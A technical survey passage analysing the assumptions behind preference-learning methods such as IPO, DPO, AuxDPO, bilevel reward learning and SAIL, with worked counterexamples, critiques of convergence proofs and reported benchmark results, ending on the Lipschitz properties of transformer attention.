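Azar and colleagues designed identity preference optimization (IPO) to keep the KL penalty effective. IPO maximizes an answer's average chance of beating answers from the distribution that produced the data, minus the usual KL penalty. This chance cannot exceed 1, whereas the log-odds that DPO fits have no upper limit. The loss for one labelled pair is

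(u/β − 1/(2β))² = (u − ½)²/β²

Every labelled pair thus has a target margin of ½, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 148. If 20% of the labels for a pair favour the other response, the best margin falls to 0.3. Fitting a single label from such a pair therefore overshoots the best margin by 0.2, whereas DPO's overshoot has no limit.

For a tabular policy, the IPO loss is quadratic in the logits. Azar and colleagues prove that the population loss has a unique minimum among policies that can produce the same answers as the reference policy, if the data distribution covers exactly those answers. Gradient descent converges to this minimum geometrically. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) shows that for log-linear policies, IPO becomes linear regression with a closed-form solution.

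IPO's target, however, differs from RLHF's, so even with unlimited Bradley-Terry labels, IPO does not generally converge to RLHF's policy. Suppose two answers appear equally often in the data and have a reward gap of d. RLHF's optimal margin is d, but IPO's is σ(d) − ½, which is 0.23 for a gap of 1 and only 0.49 for a gap of 5. With more than two answers, IPO's target also depends on which other answers are in the data.

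A finite minimizer doesn't guarantee a better model either. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately with IPO and DPO, then tested both models on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges each answer against a baseline's. The win rate was 21.5% with IPO and 24.6% with DPO.

### When the policy class is too small

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, keep Bradley-Terry labels, unlimited data and exact minimization, but drop the assumption that the policy class contains the optimum. With m combinations of prompt and answer, a reward function is a point in m-dimensional space. The implicit rewards of a policy with d parameters form a surface in that space with at most d dimensions. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO picks the point on the surface that minimizes

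Σ n(y, y′) · KL(P_true(y, y′) ‖ P_θ(y, y′))

where n(y, y′) is the number of times labellers compared the pair, and each KL term measures how far the predicted preference probability is from the true one. If the true reward lies on the surface, the minimum is zero and the counts don't matter. If it lies elsewhere, DPO fits the frequently compared pairs at the expense of the rest.

Their example has one prompt with a good, a middling and a poor answer, whose rewards are equivalent to 2, 1 and 0. The policy has a single weight, θ, and gives the good answer a probability proportional to e^(−θ), the middling one e^θ and the poor one 1. At the start θ is 0, so all three are equally likely. The implicit rewards are −βθ for the good answer, βθ for the middling one and 0 for the poor one, up to a shared constant. The policy can therefore rank the middling answer above the poor one only by ranking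 the good answer last.

The next table gives the resulting policies for β = 1, along with the RLHF objective J.

| Policy | θ | Average reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, mostly middling against poor | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| DPO, mostly good against middling | −0.5 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| DPO, mostly good against poor | −2.0 | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | −0.43 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
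| RLHF with the true reward | −1.0 | 1.42 | 1.15 |

In the worst case, DPO cuts the probability of the good answer from 33% to 9%, even though every label is sampled from the true preferences. RLHF with the true reward can't do worse than the reference policy, because the policies it optimizes over include the reference policy itself (θ = 0).

The uniform reference policy satisfies global coverage with C = 3, so Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage isn't sufficient for DPO. This is consistent with the DPO bound of Song and colleagues, which also requires an accurate implicit reward, because no value of θ provides one in this example.

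Their repair, AuxDPO, starts from what RLHF does when β is large and the policy stays near the reference. The optimum is then approximately one step of natural policy gradient,

θ⋆ ≈ θ₀ + (1/β) F⁻¹g

where F is the Fisher matrix and g is the gradient of the average reward at the reference policy. Any part of the reward that leaves g unchanged has no effect on this step. AuxDPO gives each recorded answer an adjustable offset to its implicit reward and penalizes offsets that would change g. The offsets can then absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot represent. In the example, an offset of 1.5 for both the good and the middling answer lets the model fit all three gaps exactly at θ = −1/(2β), whatever the counts.

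At β = 10, this θ is within about 5% of RLHF's optimum. At β = 1 it is half the optimum, and at β = 0.1 it is −5 instead of about −20. It has the correct sign in each case, but the proof that AuxDPO finds RLHF's policy applies only to large β.

Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro's own questions and tested on held-out ones, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. AuxDPO's advantage was clear when they trained only the last block or a small adapter, as the theory suggests, since those policy classes are the most limited. But AuxDPO also adds two adjustable numbers per comparison,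 which could help by absorbing label noise, so the accuracy gains alone don't establish that misspecification was DPO's main problem.

A large network may be flexible enough to rank every recorded pair as labelled, which lets its margins grow without limit, and still have far too few weights to represent an arbitrary reward over every possible answer. Gopalan and colleagues assume unlimited labels, so we can learn little from their analysis about a network that fits its finite training set perfectly.

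### Which method does better?

RLHF's reward model can be inadequate too, so misspecification doesn't always favour RLHF. In InstructGPT, the reward model had 6 billion parameters and the largest policy 175 billion. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares RLHF and DPO by the value of J they reach with unlimited data and exact optimization.

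| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the optimum | Both reach the optimum | DPO does at least as well |
| Policy class does not contain it | RLHF does at least as well | Either can win |

In the lower left case, RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best policy available, while DPO can produce a worse one. Collecting new answers from the current policy doesn't necessarily close this gap, even with a sampler designed to make DPO's gradient close to that of J. In the upper right case, DPO benefits from fitting the policy directly, since RLHF loses information when it fits an inadequate reward model to the preferences. If both classes are inadequate but can represent exactly the same rewards, RLHF and ordinary DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can beat both.

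With limited data, RLHF can have an advantage even when the reward and policy classes are both adequate. Shi, Song and colleagues construct a task in which only k of d features affect the reward. DPO's estimation error is at least of order d/n for n comparisons, while a reward learner restricted to sparse solutions achieves an error of about k log(d)/n. With 4,096 features of which 10 matter, these differ by a factor of about 50, ignoring constants. RLHF would not have this advantage if it fit the reward by ordinary maximum likelihood on all the features.

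RLHF can work with only local coverage because it samples from the policy during training, so the KL penalty applies to the policy's current outputs. DPO needs global coverage because it trains only on recorded answers, and the same is true of IPO. In the three-answer example of Song and colleagues, the IPO loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of the first two answers but does not constrain the third, so a minimizer can also have an infinite KL divergence from the reference.

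### A disputed fourth condition

Yang and colleagues argue that the equivalence also requires a good enough reference policy. They write δ_π for log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), which is positive when a policy prefers the answer that people prefer. If Δr is the true reward gap, RLHF's optimal policy π⋆ satisfies

δ_π⋆ = δ_ref + Δr/β

so a sufficiently negative δ_ref makes even RLHF's optimum prefer the worse answer. In their terms, DPO's derivation implicitly assumes that this never happens. Their main theorem states that DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives if and only if δ_ref > −Δr/β for every recorded pair. Otherwise, they argue, DPO seeks a relative advantage over the reference instead of absolute alignment with human preferences. Training can then get stuck at policies with δ_ref < δ_π < 0, which have a lower loss than the reference but still prefer the rejected answer.

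A small example contradicts the "only if" part. Let δ_ref = −5, Δr = 0.3 and β = 0.1, so that Δr/β = 3 and the condition fails. RLHF's optimum has δ = −5 + 3 = −2 and gives the better answer only 0.14 times the probability of the worse one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer the better answer with probability σ(0.3), about 57%. The population DPO loss is lowest where σ(0.1 · (δ + 5)) equals this probability, so 0.1 · (δ + 5) = 0.3 and δ is again −2. Both methods give the same policy, and the calculation does not depend on the sign of δ.

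The proof reaches a different conclusion because it changes its assumption about the labels halfway through. Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model in the "if" part, but in the "only if" part the better answer always wins. Yang and colleagues show that raising δ above RLHF's optimum then lowers the DPO loss, but with such labels raising δ lowers the loss whether or not their condition holds. If δ_ref were 0, for example, RLHF's optimum would be δ = 3, and minimizing the DPO loss would still raise δ past it without limit. This is the problem of one-sided labels that Azar and colleagues described, and it doesn't depend on the quality of the reference policy. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the algebraic substitution in DPO's derivation is valid for either sign of δ.

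Their observation about relative advantage is correct, but it also applies to RLHF's optimum. Wills and colleagues make a similar point when they prove that a DPO loss within 0.005 of the ideal guarantees accuracy within 10 percentage points of the best possible. Accuracy here means how often the policy raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the other answer's, compared with the reference. A policy can score perfectly on this measure and still give the worse answer more often than the better one.

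The argument about getting stuck is also partly right, because training can slow down greatly, though it never stops. With one-sided labels, β = 0.1 and the tabular gradient flow above, moving δ from −5 to 0 takes t ≈ 57, while moving it from −47 to 0 takes about 5,700.

Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs violate their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The average Δr/β was 0.20, which implies an average reward gap of 0.02. If that gap were on the Bradley-Terry scale, people would prefer the better answer 50.5% of the time, so the reward scores are probably on a much smaller scale. A larger scale would lower the violation rate but not eliminate it, because δ_ref had a standard deviation of 47. Answer length could account for much of that spread, since each extra token makes an answer less probable.

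Constrained preference optimization (CPO) aims to enforce absolute preference by subtracting γ(1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)) from the DPO margin inside the loss. This deliberately moves the optimum away from that of standard RLHF. Taken literally, the formula gives an enormous correction for long answers, because their reference probabilities are tiny. With γ = 0.25 and a reference probability of 10^(−100), the correction exceeds 10^99, and training would push δ upwards at full strength with no practical limit.

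CPO nevertheless did better than DPO in the paper's experiments, scoring 32.6% against 28.9% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The researchers also damaged the reference model by training it on rejected answers from 20% to 40% of the dataset. DPO then won 15% to 17% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length, while CPO won 24% to 28%. A bad reference policy therefore hurts DPO, but the experiments did not include a model trained with RLHF, whose KL penalty would pull it towards the same damaged reference.

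## What must be assumed for bilevel reward learning to converge?

Bilevel reward learning provably converges only if the best policy for a reward changes smoothly when the reward changes. Most theorems get this from gradient domination, an invertible Fisher matrix or a policy class that nearly contains the optimum. The first two fail for a language model over the full range of its weights. The most careful recent theorem replaces them with a condition at the starting policy, but it requires a KL penalty strong enough to keep the policy close to where it started.

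### Two coupled problems

When developers collect new comparisons from a policy they have just trained, the reward model influences its own future data. Gaur, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization*, argue that online methods which simply alternate between fitting the reward and training the policy ignore this dependence. The bilevel formulation writes it into the loss. Let φ be the weights of the reward model and θ those of the policy. The lower-level problem is ordinary RLHF with the reward r_φ, which means minimizing

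g(φ, θ) = −(average reward − β · KL(π_θ‖π_ref))

Call its solution θ⋆(φ). The upper-level problem is to minimize

F(φ) = f(φ, θ⋆(φ))

where f(φ, θ) is the average logistic loss of r_φ on pairs of answers that the policy π_θ writes and labellers judge.

The minimizer of F is generally not the true reward, even with unlimited Bradley-Terry labels. Suppose a prompt has two answers whose true rewards differ by 1, and the reference policy gives each a probability of ½. If the reward model puts the gap at w, the lower-level solution picks the better answer with probability p = σ(w/β). Two samples from this policy differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and a pair of identical answers always costs log 2. Hence

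F(w) = log 2 − 2p(1 − p)(log 2 − h(w))

where h(w) is the expected loss on a pair of different answers. The true gap of 1 minimizes h but not F. At β = 0.1, F is lowest at a gap of about 0.15, because a larger gap makes the policy so one-sided that it seldom writes two different answers. The policy for a gap of 0.15 picks the better answer about 81% of the time, while the best policy for the true reward does so more than 99.99% of the time.

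A language model rarely writes the same long answer twice, but the bias remains whenever a better policy writes answers that are closer in quality, because labels for such pairs are harder to predict. Convergence theorems for F do not address this bias.

### Where the inverse Hessian comes from

Changing φ changes F directly and also through the policy. With subscripts for partial derivatives, the total gradient is

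∇F = f_φ + (dθ⋆/dφ)ᵀ f_θ

Ordinary reward fitting uses only f_φ. To find the policy's response dθ⋆/dφ, note that g_θ is zero at θ⋆(φ) for every φ. Differentiating this equation gives g_θφ + g_θθ · dθ⋆/dφ = 0, and therefore

∇F = f_φ − g_φθ (g_θθ)⁻¹ f_θ

The matrix g_θθ is the Hessian of the policy's training loss and has as many entries as the Fisher matrix. Iterative methods can avoid storing it, but they still need second derivatives.

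Classical proofs assume that g is μ-strongly convex in θ, so the solution θ⋆ is unique, the Hessian is invertible, and the norm of its inverse is at most 1/μ. Together with bounds on the other derivatives, this bound makes F smooth, so gradient descent on F has a safe range of step sizes.

The training loss isn't strongly convex even for the two-answer policy. With p = σ(θ), w = 1 and β = 0.1, the curvature of g is about −0.05 at θ = −3, where the policy picks the better answer 5% of the time. At the solution, θ⋆ = 10, the curvature is positive but only 4.5 × 10^(−6), so its inverse is about 220,000. The true response dθ⋆/dw is only 1/β = 10, because the mixed derivative g_θw, which multiplies this inverse, is also tiny. A proof that bounds the two factors separately, using the bound of ¼ on the mixed derivative, would show only that the response is at most 55,000.

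Convexity of the lower-level loss alone isn't enough to guarantee convergence. With two answers and no KL penalty, that loss is −wp, where p is the probability of choosing the first answer and w is its reward minus the other's. The loss is linear in p and therefore convex, but the best policy jumps from one answer to the other as w passes zero, and an upper-level loss that depends on the policy can jump with it. The KL penalty smooths the jump, since p = σ(w/β) has a slope of at most 1/(4β), or 2.5 at β = 0.1.

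*On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization* (Chen, Xu and Zhang, 2024) proves that finding a point with a small total gradient can be intractable when the lower level is convex but not strongly convex. This result covers zero-respecting algorithms, which change a parameter only after some gradient has had a nonzero entry for it. The paper also proves that the problem is tractable when the lower level satisfies gradient domination, even without convexity. This helps explain why so many theorems about bilevel reward learning assume gradient domination.

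### Avoiding the inverse

The penalty method estimates the policy's response by training a second policy. Let θ_c minimize g + c·f for a small number c, so that the second policy also tries slightly to lower the upper-level loss. As c shrinks, (θ_c − θ⋆)/c approaches −(g_θθ)⁻¹ f_θ, the product that the total gradient needs. This gives

∇F ≈ f_φ(φ, θ_c) + [g_φ(φ, θ_c) − g_φ(φ, θ⋆)]/c

The formula contains only first derivatives. Since g_φ is minus the average of ∇r_φ over the policy's answers, the bracket compares this average under the two policies.

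With enough curvature and smoothness, the approximation error is proportional to c, but dividing by c also magnifies sampling noise. If c is 0.01 and two averages from separate samples each have a standard error of 0.01, their difference divided by c has a standard error of about 1.4. Reducing the squared error to ε requires c² of order ε, and then about ε^(−2) samples for each reward update. With about ε^(−1) updates, the total is about ε^(−3) samples.

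Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the total to about ε^(−2). They evaluate both policies on the same samples, suitably weighted, so the difference between the two noise terms shrinks along with c. The difference between the critic's errors for the two policies must also shrink with c, because dividing by c makes even a small difference large. Their proof therefore bounds this difference directly rather than relying only on accurate estimates for each policy.

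The exact solution of the RLHF objective offers another way around the Hessian. Since π⋆(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r_φ(y)/β), its response to the reward is

∇_φ log π⋆(y) = (∇r_φ(y) − average of ∇r_φ under π⋆)/β

Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, extend this idea to problems with many successive decisions and an entropy bonus. A network may be unable to represent the exact solution, so they assume that the log-probabilities of the best policy it can represent differ from those of the exact solution by at most ε_kl on average. They also assume that the gradients of these log-probabilities with respect to the reward parameters differ by at most ε_fd.

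The resulting error in the total gradient is of order ε_kl + ε_fd, and more data does not reduce it. The error can be large. For example, if a network can't distinguish two answers and always gives each a probability of ½, its true response to the reward gap is zero. But at w = 0 and β = 0.1, the formula gives a change of 5 in the better answer's log-probability per unit of reward.

### What each theorem assumes

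*PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) uses the inverse Hessian itself. Shen, Yang and Chen (2025) developed a penalty approach in *Principled Penalty-Based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*. For finite problems, Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025) used the exact form of the optimal policy in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-Gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*.

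*On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Singh and colleagues, 2025) extends the penalty method to continuous problems. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that updates the reward, policy and critic together instead of retraining the policy after each change of reward.

The table draws on comparisons by Saxena and colleagues and by Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal. All rates are for reaching a squared gradient norm of at most ε and omit constant and logarithmic factors.

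| Work | States and actions | Main conditions on the lower level | Target | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARL | Continuous | Gradient domination, a unique solution, conditions on the Hessian | Small gradient of F | ε^(−1) updates |
| Shen, Yang and Chen | Finite | Structure of tabular policies | Small gradient of a penalized version of F | ε^(−1) updates |
| Yang, Gao and Yuan | Finite | Entropy bonus and exact optimal policy | Small gradient of F | ε^(−3.5) samples |
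| Gaur, Singh and colleagues | Continuous | Gradient domination with one constant | Small gradient of F | ε^(−3) samples |
| Zeng and colleagues | Finite | Gradient domination that depends on the penalty, conditions on the Hessian | Small gradient of F | ε^(−3) samples at a fixed penalty |
| Saxena and colleagues | Continuous | Entropy bonus, best policy close to the exact solution | Small gradient of F, up to a fixed error | ε^(−2) samples |
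| Gaur and colleagues (November 2026) | Continuous states, finite actions | Curvature at the starting policy, strong KL penalty, exactly representable values | Small gradient of F for a solution near the start | ε^(−2) samples |

At ε = 0.01, these sample rates range from 10^4 to 10^7. The comparison is rough because the constants and even the definitions of F differ. In *Lower Complexity Bounds for Nonconvex-Strongly-Convex Bilevel Optimization* (2026), Ji proves that zero-respecting methods need at least order ε^(−2) noisy gradients on some problems with strongly convex lower levels. That matches the best exponent in the table, but Ji studies a different class of problems, so the result doesn't prove that ε^(−2) is optimal for reward learning.

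The two most recent papers, by the same three researchers, differ on where Gaur, Singh and colleagues assume gradient domination. Saxena and colleagues place it on the upper-level objective, while Gaur and colleagues place it on the lower level. The assumption is clearly useful to the penalty method on the lower level, where the method must train two policies almost to their optima for each reward update.

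Every target in the table is only a small gradient, and the theorems for finite problems cover only tabular policies.

### Gradient domination fails over the full range of weights

For the lower level, gradient domination would have to hold with a single positive constant μ at all weights. Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal give a simple policy that violates it. There is one state and two actions with rewards 1 and 0, and the policy picks the good action with probability

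π(1) = ½ + ¼ sin θ

Both probabilities stay between ¼ and ¾, and every derivative is bounded. At θ = −π/2, the policy has an average reward of ¼, the lowest possible, while the best policy has ¾. The slope ¼ cos θ is zero at that point, so no positive μ satisfies the condition there.

Gradient ascent on the reward would leave this point after any small disturbance, since the reward rises on both sides. Gaur and colleagues therefore also construct a policy with a genuine trap:

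π(1) = ½ + (cos θ + ½ cos 2θ)/6

The probability of picking the good action peaks at ¾ when θ = 0 and has a lower peak of 5/12 at θ = π. If training takes small exact gradient steps from anywhere strictly between 2π/3 and 4π/3, it converges to the lower peak. Training can get stuck this way however strong the KL penalty towards a uniform reference policy is. With β = 0.1, a third of all starting points lead to a policy that picks the good action 42% of the time, although 75% is achievable.

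Neural networks can fail in the same way as this unusual sine-and-cosine parameterization. Suppose a network has at least two hidden layers, all its hidden weights are zero, and its activation function maps zero to zero. Then changing any single weight has no first-order effect on the output, so the gradient at that point is zero for every reward.

A more general argument in the same paper rules out gradient domination over all weights for any twice-differentiable loss that is bounded and not constant. If the weights start where the loss is above its lowest value and follow the gradient uphill, the gap between the loss and that value grows at a rate equal to the squared norm of the gradient. Gradient domination would make this rate at least 2μ times the gap, so the gap would grow at least as fast as e^(2μt) and the loss would eventually exceed any upper bound.

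Gaur and colleagues use this argument for their network, whose outputs are bounded, but it also applies to a language model with bounded rewards, finitely many prompts and a cap on answer length. The average reward is then bounded, and so is the KL penalty, because KL(π‖π_ref) cannot exceed the largest value of log(1/π_ref(y|x)). Therefore, if the model is twice differentiable in its weights, gradient domination cannot hold everywhere in weight space, no matter how wide the network or how large β is.

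The contradiction disappears on a bounded region because the uphill path can leave the region, but the gradient domination constant μ may be very small. For example, the function tanh²θ satisfies gradient domination between −A and A with μ = 2/cosh⁴(A), which is 0.35 for A = 1 and about 7 × 10^(−8) for A = 5.

### From a good value to the right weights

The 2024 preprint by Gaur and colleagues assumes a weaker form of gradient domination for the reward's loss and gives a rate of ε^(−7/2) for reward and policy networks. But the penalty formula requires the weights θ⋆ and θ_c, and policy training usually guarantees only that the objective's value is close to its maximum, so a proof must connect closeness in value to those weights.

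Assuming that the distance to the optimum is at most a constant C times the value gap would connect them, but this contradicts smoothness. Let J be the RLHF objective as a function of the weights, with a maximum at θ⋆ in the interior of the allowed region. Its gradient is zero at θ⋆, so smoothness with constant L gives

J(θ⋆) − J(θ) ≤ (L/2)‖θ − θ⋆‖²

Combining this with ‖θ − θ⋆‖ ≤ C(J(θ⋆) − J(θ)) gives ‖θ − θ⋆‖ ≥ 2/(CL) for every θ other than θ⋆, so no other weights could exist closer to θ⋆ than 2/(CL). For J = −θ², a point at distance 0.01 from θ⋆ has a value gap of 0.0001, which requires C ≥ 100, and a point at distance 0.001 requires C ≥ 1,000.

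The assumption can hold if the maximum lies on a boundary of the parameter space. For example, if a policy's only parameter is the probability p of the better answer and there is no KL penalty, the maximum is at p = 1 and the value gap is exactly proportional to 1 − p. A policy parameterized by a network's logits has no such boundary.

Gradient domination avoids this contradiction and still links value to weights, because it implies that the distance from the weights to the nearest optimum is at most √(2/μ) times the square root of the value gap. The 2025 analysis by Gaur, Singh and colleagues relies on gradient domination, so it can use this bound wherever that assumption holds. However, the bound requires extra accuracy in the value. To guarantee weights within 0.001 of an optimum when μ = 1, policy training must reduce the value gap to 5 × 10^(−7).

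### A condition at the starting policy

Gaur and colleagues replace the assumption of gradient domination everywhere with one about the reference policy, where training begins. They train r numbers, which determine all the network's weights through a fixed map. They assume that changing these numbers in any direction from their starting values changes the policy's probabilities at a rate bounded away from zero. Formally, the Fisher matrix of the reference policy, restricted to these r directions, has a smallest eigenvalue λ > 0. Developers can test this for a given map on sampled starting states.

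Under this condition, the KL penalty has positive curvature at the reference policy, where the penalty is lowest and its Hessian is the Fisher matrix. If the third derivatives are bounded, much of that curvature remains within some radius of the reference policy. A large enough β then makes the penalty's curvature outweigh any negative curvature from the reward and keeps the best policy inside the radius. The lower-level problem is therefore strongly convex in that region for every reward the model can express. The proof also shows that training stays in the region with high probability, which many local analyses assume.

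The two-answer policy shows how restrictive this is. With a reference probability of ½, the KL penalty is convex in θ only while |θ| is below about 1.54, so the policy's probabilities must stay between 18% and 82%. The solution is θ = w/β, which for a reward gap of 1 falls inside this range only if β is above 0.65. The paper's inequalities are stricter. Even with favourable constants, they require β to be at least about 25 for this policy, and the best policy then picks the better answer just 51% of the time. The theorem also keeps β fixed, so it doesn't cover starting with a strong penalty and then reducing it.

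The theorem also assumes that rewards and their derivatives are bounded and that the critic satisfies a demanding realizability condition. A fixed, finite set of features must exactly represent the expected future reward, including the KL cost, of every policy in the region. Gaur and colleagues themselves show that this condition fails in a simple case. Suppose the state s is a number between −1 and 1, the action a is −1 or 1, and the policy's score is aαs, where α is an adjustable weight. The KL cost then contains the term log cosh(αs), and no finite set of features can represent this function for every α in an interval.

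The paper's worked example avoids the problem by letting the policy depend only on whether the state is negative. The policy network has two hidden layers of eight units, but training adjusts just two numbers. In this example, the true gradient of F can be calculated and used to test the predicted rate. The theory predicts that the average squared gradient falls like N^(−1/2) with N interactions. Across ten random seeds, the fitted exponents were about −0.505. Using eight times as many interactions cut the squared gradient by a factor of about 2.86, against a predicted 2.83, whether or not the critic started out accurate.

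This is good evidence that the rate is right when the assumptions hold, since the example was built to satisfy them. The paper also reports a higher average return than the 2025 method on a simulated walking task. The theorem doesn't cover the networks in that experiment, because they have two layers of 1,024 units and train without the restricted map.

### The Fisher matrix of a language model is singular

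Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, assume that the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix is at least μ_F > 0 for all weights within a given distance of their initial values. They consider a log-linear policy and suggest that training only the last layer of a language model approximates one.

The condition fails for that layer. Adding the same vector a to every token's output embedding w_v adds the same amount, a · h, to every logit w_v · h. This leaves every probability unchanged, so the Fisher matrix is zero in that direction. A model with hidden vectors of length 4,096 has 4,096 independent directions of this kind.

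Training more layers adds more such directions. For example, each attention head multiplies its input by a value matrix and later by an output matrix. Multiplying the value matrix by any invertible matrix A and the output matrix by the inverse of A leaves the head's output unchanged. For a head of dimension 128, this adds another 16,384 directions.

One reply is to restrict the condition to directions that matter, as Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal do with their r numbers. Excluding a shared shift of the output embeddings is harmless, because gradient descent never moves in a direction along which the loss is constant.

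Removing those directions still doesn't make μ_F large. If the features have length at most 1, as Wu, Liu and colleagues assume, the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix sum to at most 1, so the smallest of d eigenvalues is at most 1/d. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 4,096-dimensional hidden vectors, the last layer has about 205 million weights, so μ_F is at most about 5 × 10^(−9).

Another reply is that very wide networks can satisfy gradient domination near their starting weights even when the Fisher matrix is singular. The usual argument assumes the network has enough weights to adjust its output on every training example independently. But the lower-level problem in bilevel reward learning averages over every answer the policy could write. No network has enough weights to do that for 10^470 answers, so the argument needs another condition that limits which answers matter.

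### SAIL: two levels reduced to one

SAIL, which Ding and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the DPO formula to eliminate the lower level. If every reward has the form β log(π_θ/π_ref), the best policy for that reward is π_θ itself. Training then maximizes

S(θ) = average of log σ(u) over labelled pairs written by the current policy

where u is the DPO margin. Unlike ordinary DPO, SAIL takes into account that changing θ changes which pairs the policy writes. In the earlier two-answer example, S is exactly −F with w = βθ. Its best margin at β = 0.1 is therefore also about 0.15 instead of the true gap of 1.

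Wu, Liu and colleagues set out to prove that S is strongly concave near the start. Besides the Fisher condition, their theorem assumes a log-linear policy with features of length at most 1, weights within a distance B of the starting weights, and βB < 0.174. No margin can exceed 2βB in size, so every margin lies between −0.348 and 0.348. The implied chance of preferring one answer to another is therefore between 41% and 59%, however lopsided the true preferences are. At β = 0.1, the policy can change the odds between two answers by a factor of at most about 32, whereas the best RLHF policy for a reward gap of 1 changes them by a factor of 22,000.

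Even this limited guarantee is wrong, because the proof contains a sign error. One term in the Hessian of S is log σ(u) times the Hessian of the pair's log-probability. Log σ(u) is negative and that Hessian has no positive eigenvalues, so the product can only work against concavity. The proof counts it as a help. With x = 2βB, the condition for concavity as printed is

log(2 + e^x + e^(−x)) − e^x > 0

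With the sign corrected, it becomes −x − e^x > 0, which no B satisfies.

A small example confirms that the statement itself is false. It has three answers with features −1, 0 and 1, a uniform starting policy and β = 0.1. The two outer answers have reward 1, the middle one has reward 0, and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. For B = 1, all the theorem's conditions hold. But S is −0.693 at the starting weight θ = 0 and −0.688 at both θ = −1 and θ = 1, which is impossible for a concave function. By symmetry, the gradient at θ = 0 is zero, so exact gradient ascent from the starting policy stays at θ = 0.

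In an appendix, Wu and colleagues also prove that SAIL reaches a small gradient for general smooth policies, using about ε^(−2) samples. That result doesn't depend on the faulty step, but in the three-answer example the starting policy already has a small gradient.

Their main proposal, SAIL-RevKL, subtracts γ · KL(π_ref‖π_θ) from S. For a log-linear policy, the Hessian of this reverse KL divergence is the Fisher matrix, so a large enough γ makes the objective strongly concave over the whole allowed region. This survives the sign error, but the required γ increases to

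γ > 4(x + e^x), where x is now 2β times the radius of the region

At β = 0.1 and a radius of 10, the corrected condition requires γ above about 38, while the printed formula gives about 21. The corrected threshold is above 4 even for a tiny region.

Such a penalty keeps the policy close to the reference. At the start, S = −log 2 and the penalty is zero if the reference is the starting policy. Since S cannot exceed zero, the best regularized policy has a reverse KL divergence of at most (log 2)/γ, which is 0.17 for γ = 4. A policy that starts with two equally likely answers could then raise the probability of the better one to at most 77%.

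Given strong concavity, Wu and colleagues claim convergence to the regularized maximum with about (1/ε) log(1/ε) samples. Their printed bound on the value gap shrinks only if L/μ is below about 1.62. A companion bound on the distance to the maximizer has no such restriction if the steps are small enough, and leads to the same kind of rate. They can derive L from their other assumptions, but they find that value too large for a meaningful rate, so they assume a smaller one without checking whether the objective has it.

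In the experiments, a GPT-4 judge compared each model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. After training on UltraFeedback, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model won 22% of comparisons with DPO, 23% with SAIL and 34% with SAIL-RevKL. The 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 won 11%, 15% and 30%. For Phi-3, however, SAIL-RevKL mostly replaced ties with wins and losses. It lost 30% of comparisons, up from 25% with SAIL, and its average score was slightly further below that of the dataset's answers than SAIL's was.

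These runs used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices throughout the network. Wu and colleagues also trained only the last layer, to match their theory more closely. Llama 3's win rate was then 0% with DPO, 5% with SAIL and between 7% and 13% with SAIL-RevKL, depending on whether γ was 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. All three values are far below the corrected threshold of 4, so the proof of strong concavity can't explain the improvement.

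## Are large transformers smooth, Lipschitz and bounded?

Large transformers are neither smooth nor Lipschitz over all possible weights, and their log-probabilities have no lower bound. Finite constants usually exist if the weights stay in a bounded region, but the provable ones are far too large to be useful. Measurements during pretraining show curvature rising to the level at which the textbook descent argument fails. Fine-tuning takes smaller steps and may avoid this problem, but the main measurements were made on next-token prediction, not preference training.

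### Inputs and weights

A network is Lipschitz in its inputs if slightly changing the vectors that represent the text can't change its output much. It is Lipschitz in its weights if the same is true of a small training update. Convergence theorems need continuity in the weights, usually in the stronger form of smoothness.

Most results about transformers concern the inputs. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard dot-product attention is not Lipschitz. Attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over all the tokens. If each token is a single number, the output for the first token is

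f₁ = Σ p_j x_j, with p_j proportional to exp(a · x₁ · x_j)

When x₁ = 0, all N tokens get equal weight, and the slope of f₁ with respect to x₁ is a times the variance of the tokens, plus 1/N. For the three tokens 0, s and −s with a = 1, the slope is (2s² + 1)/3, which is 67 when s = 10 and about 6,700 when s = 100. Because the slope grows without bound as s increases, no single Lipschitz constant holds for every input.

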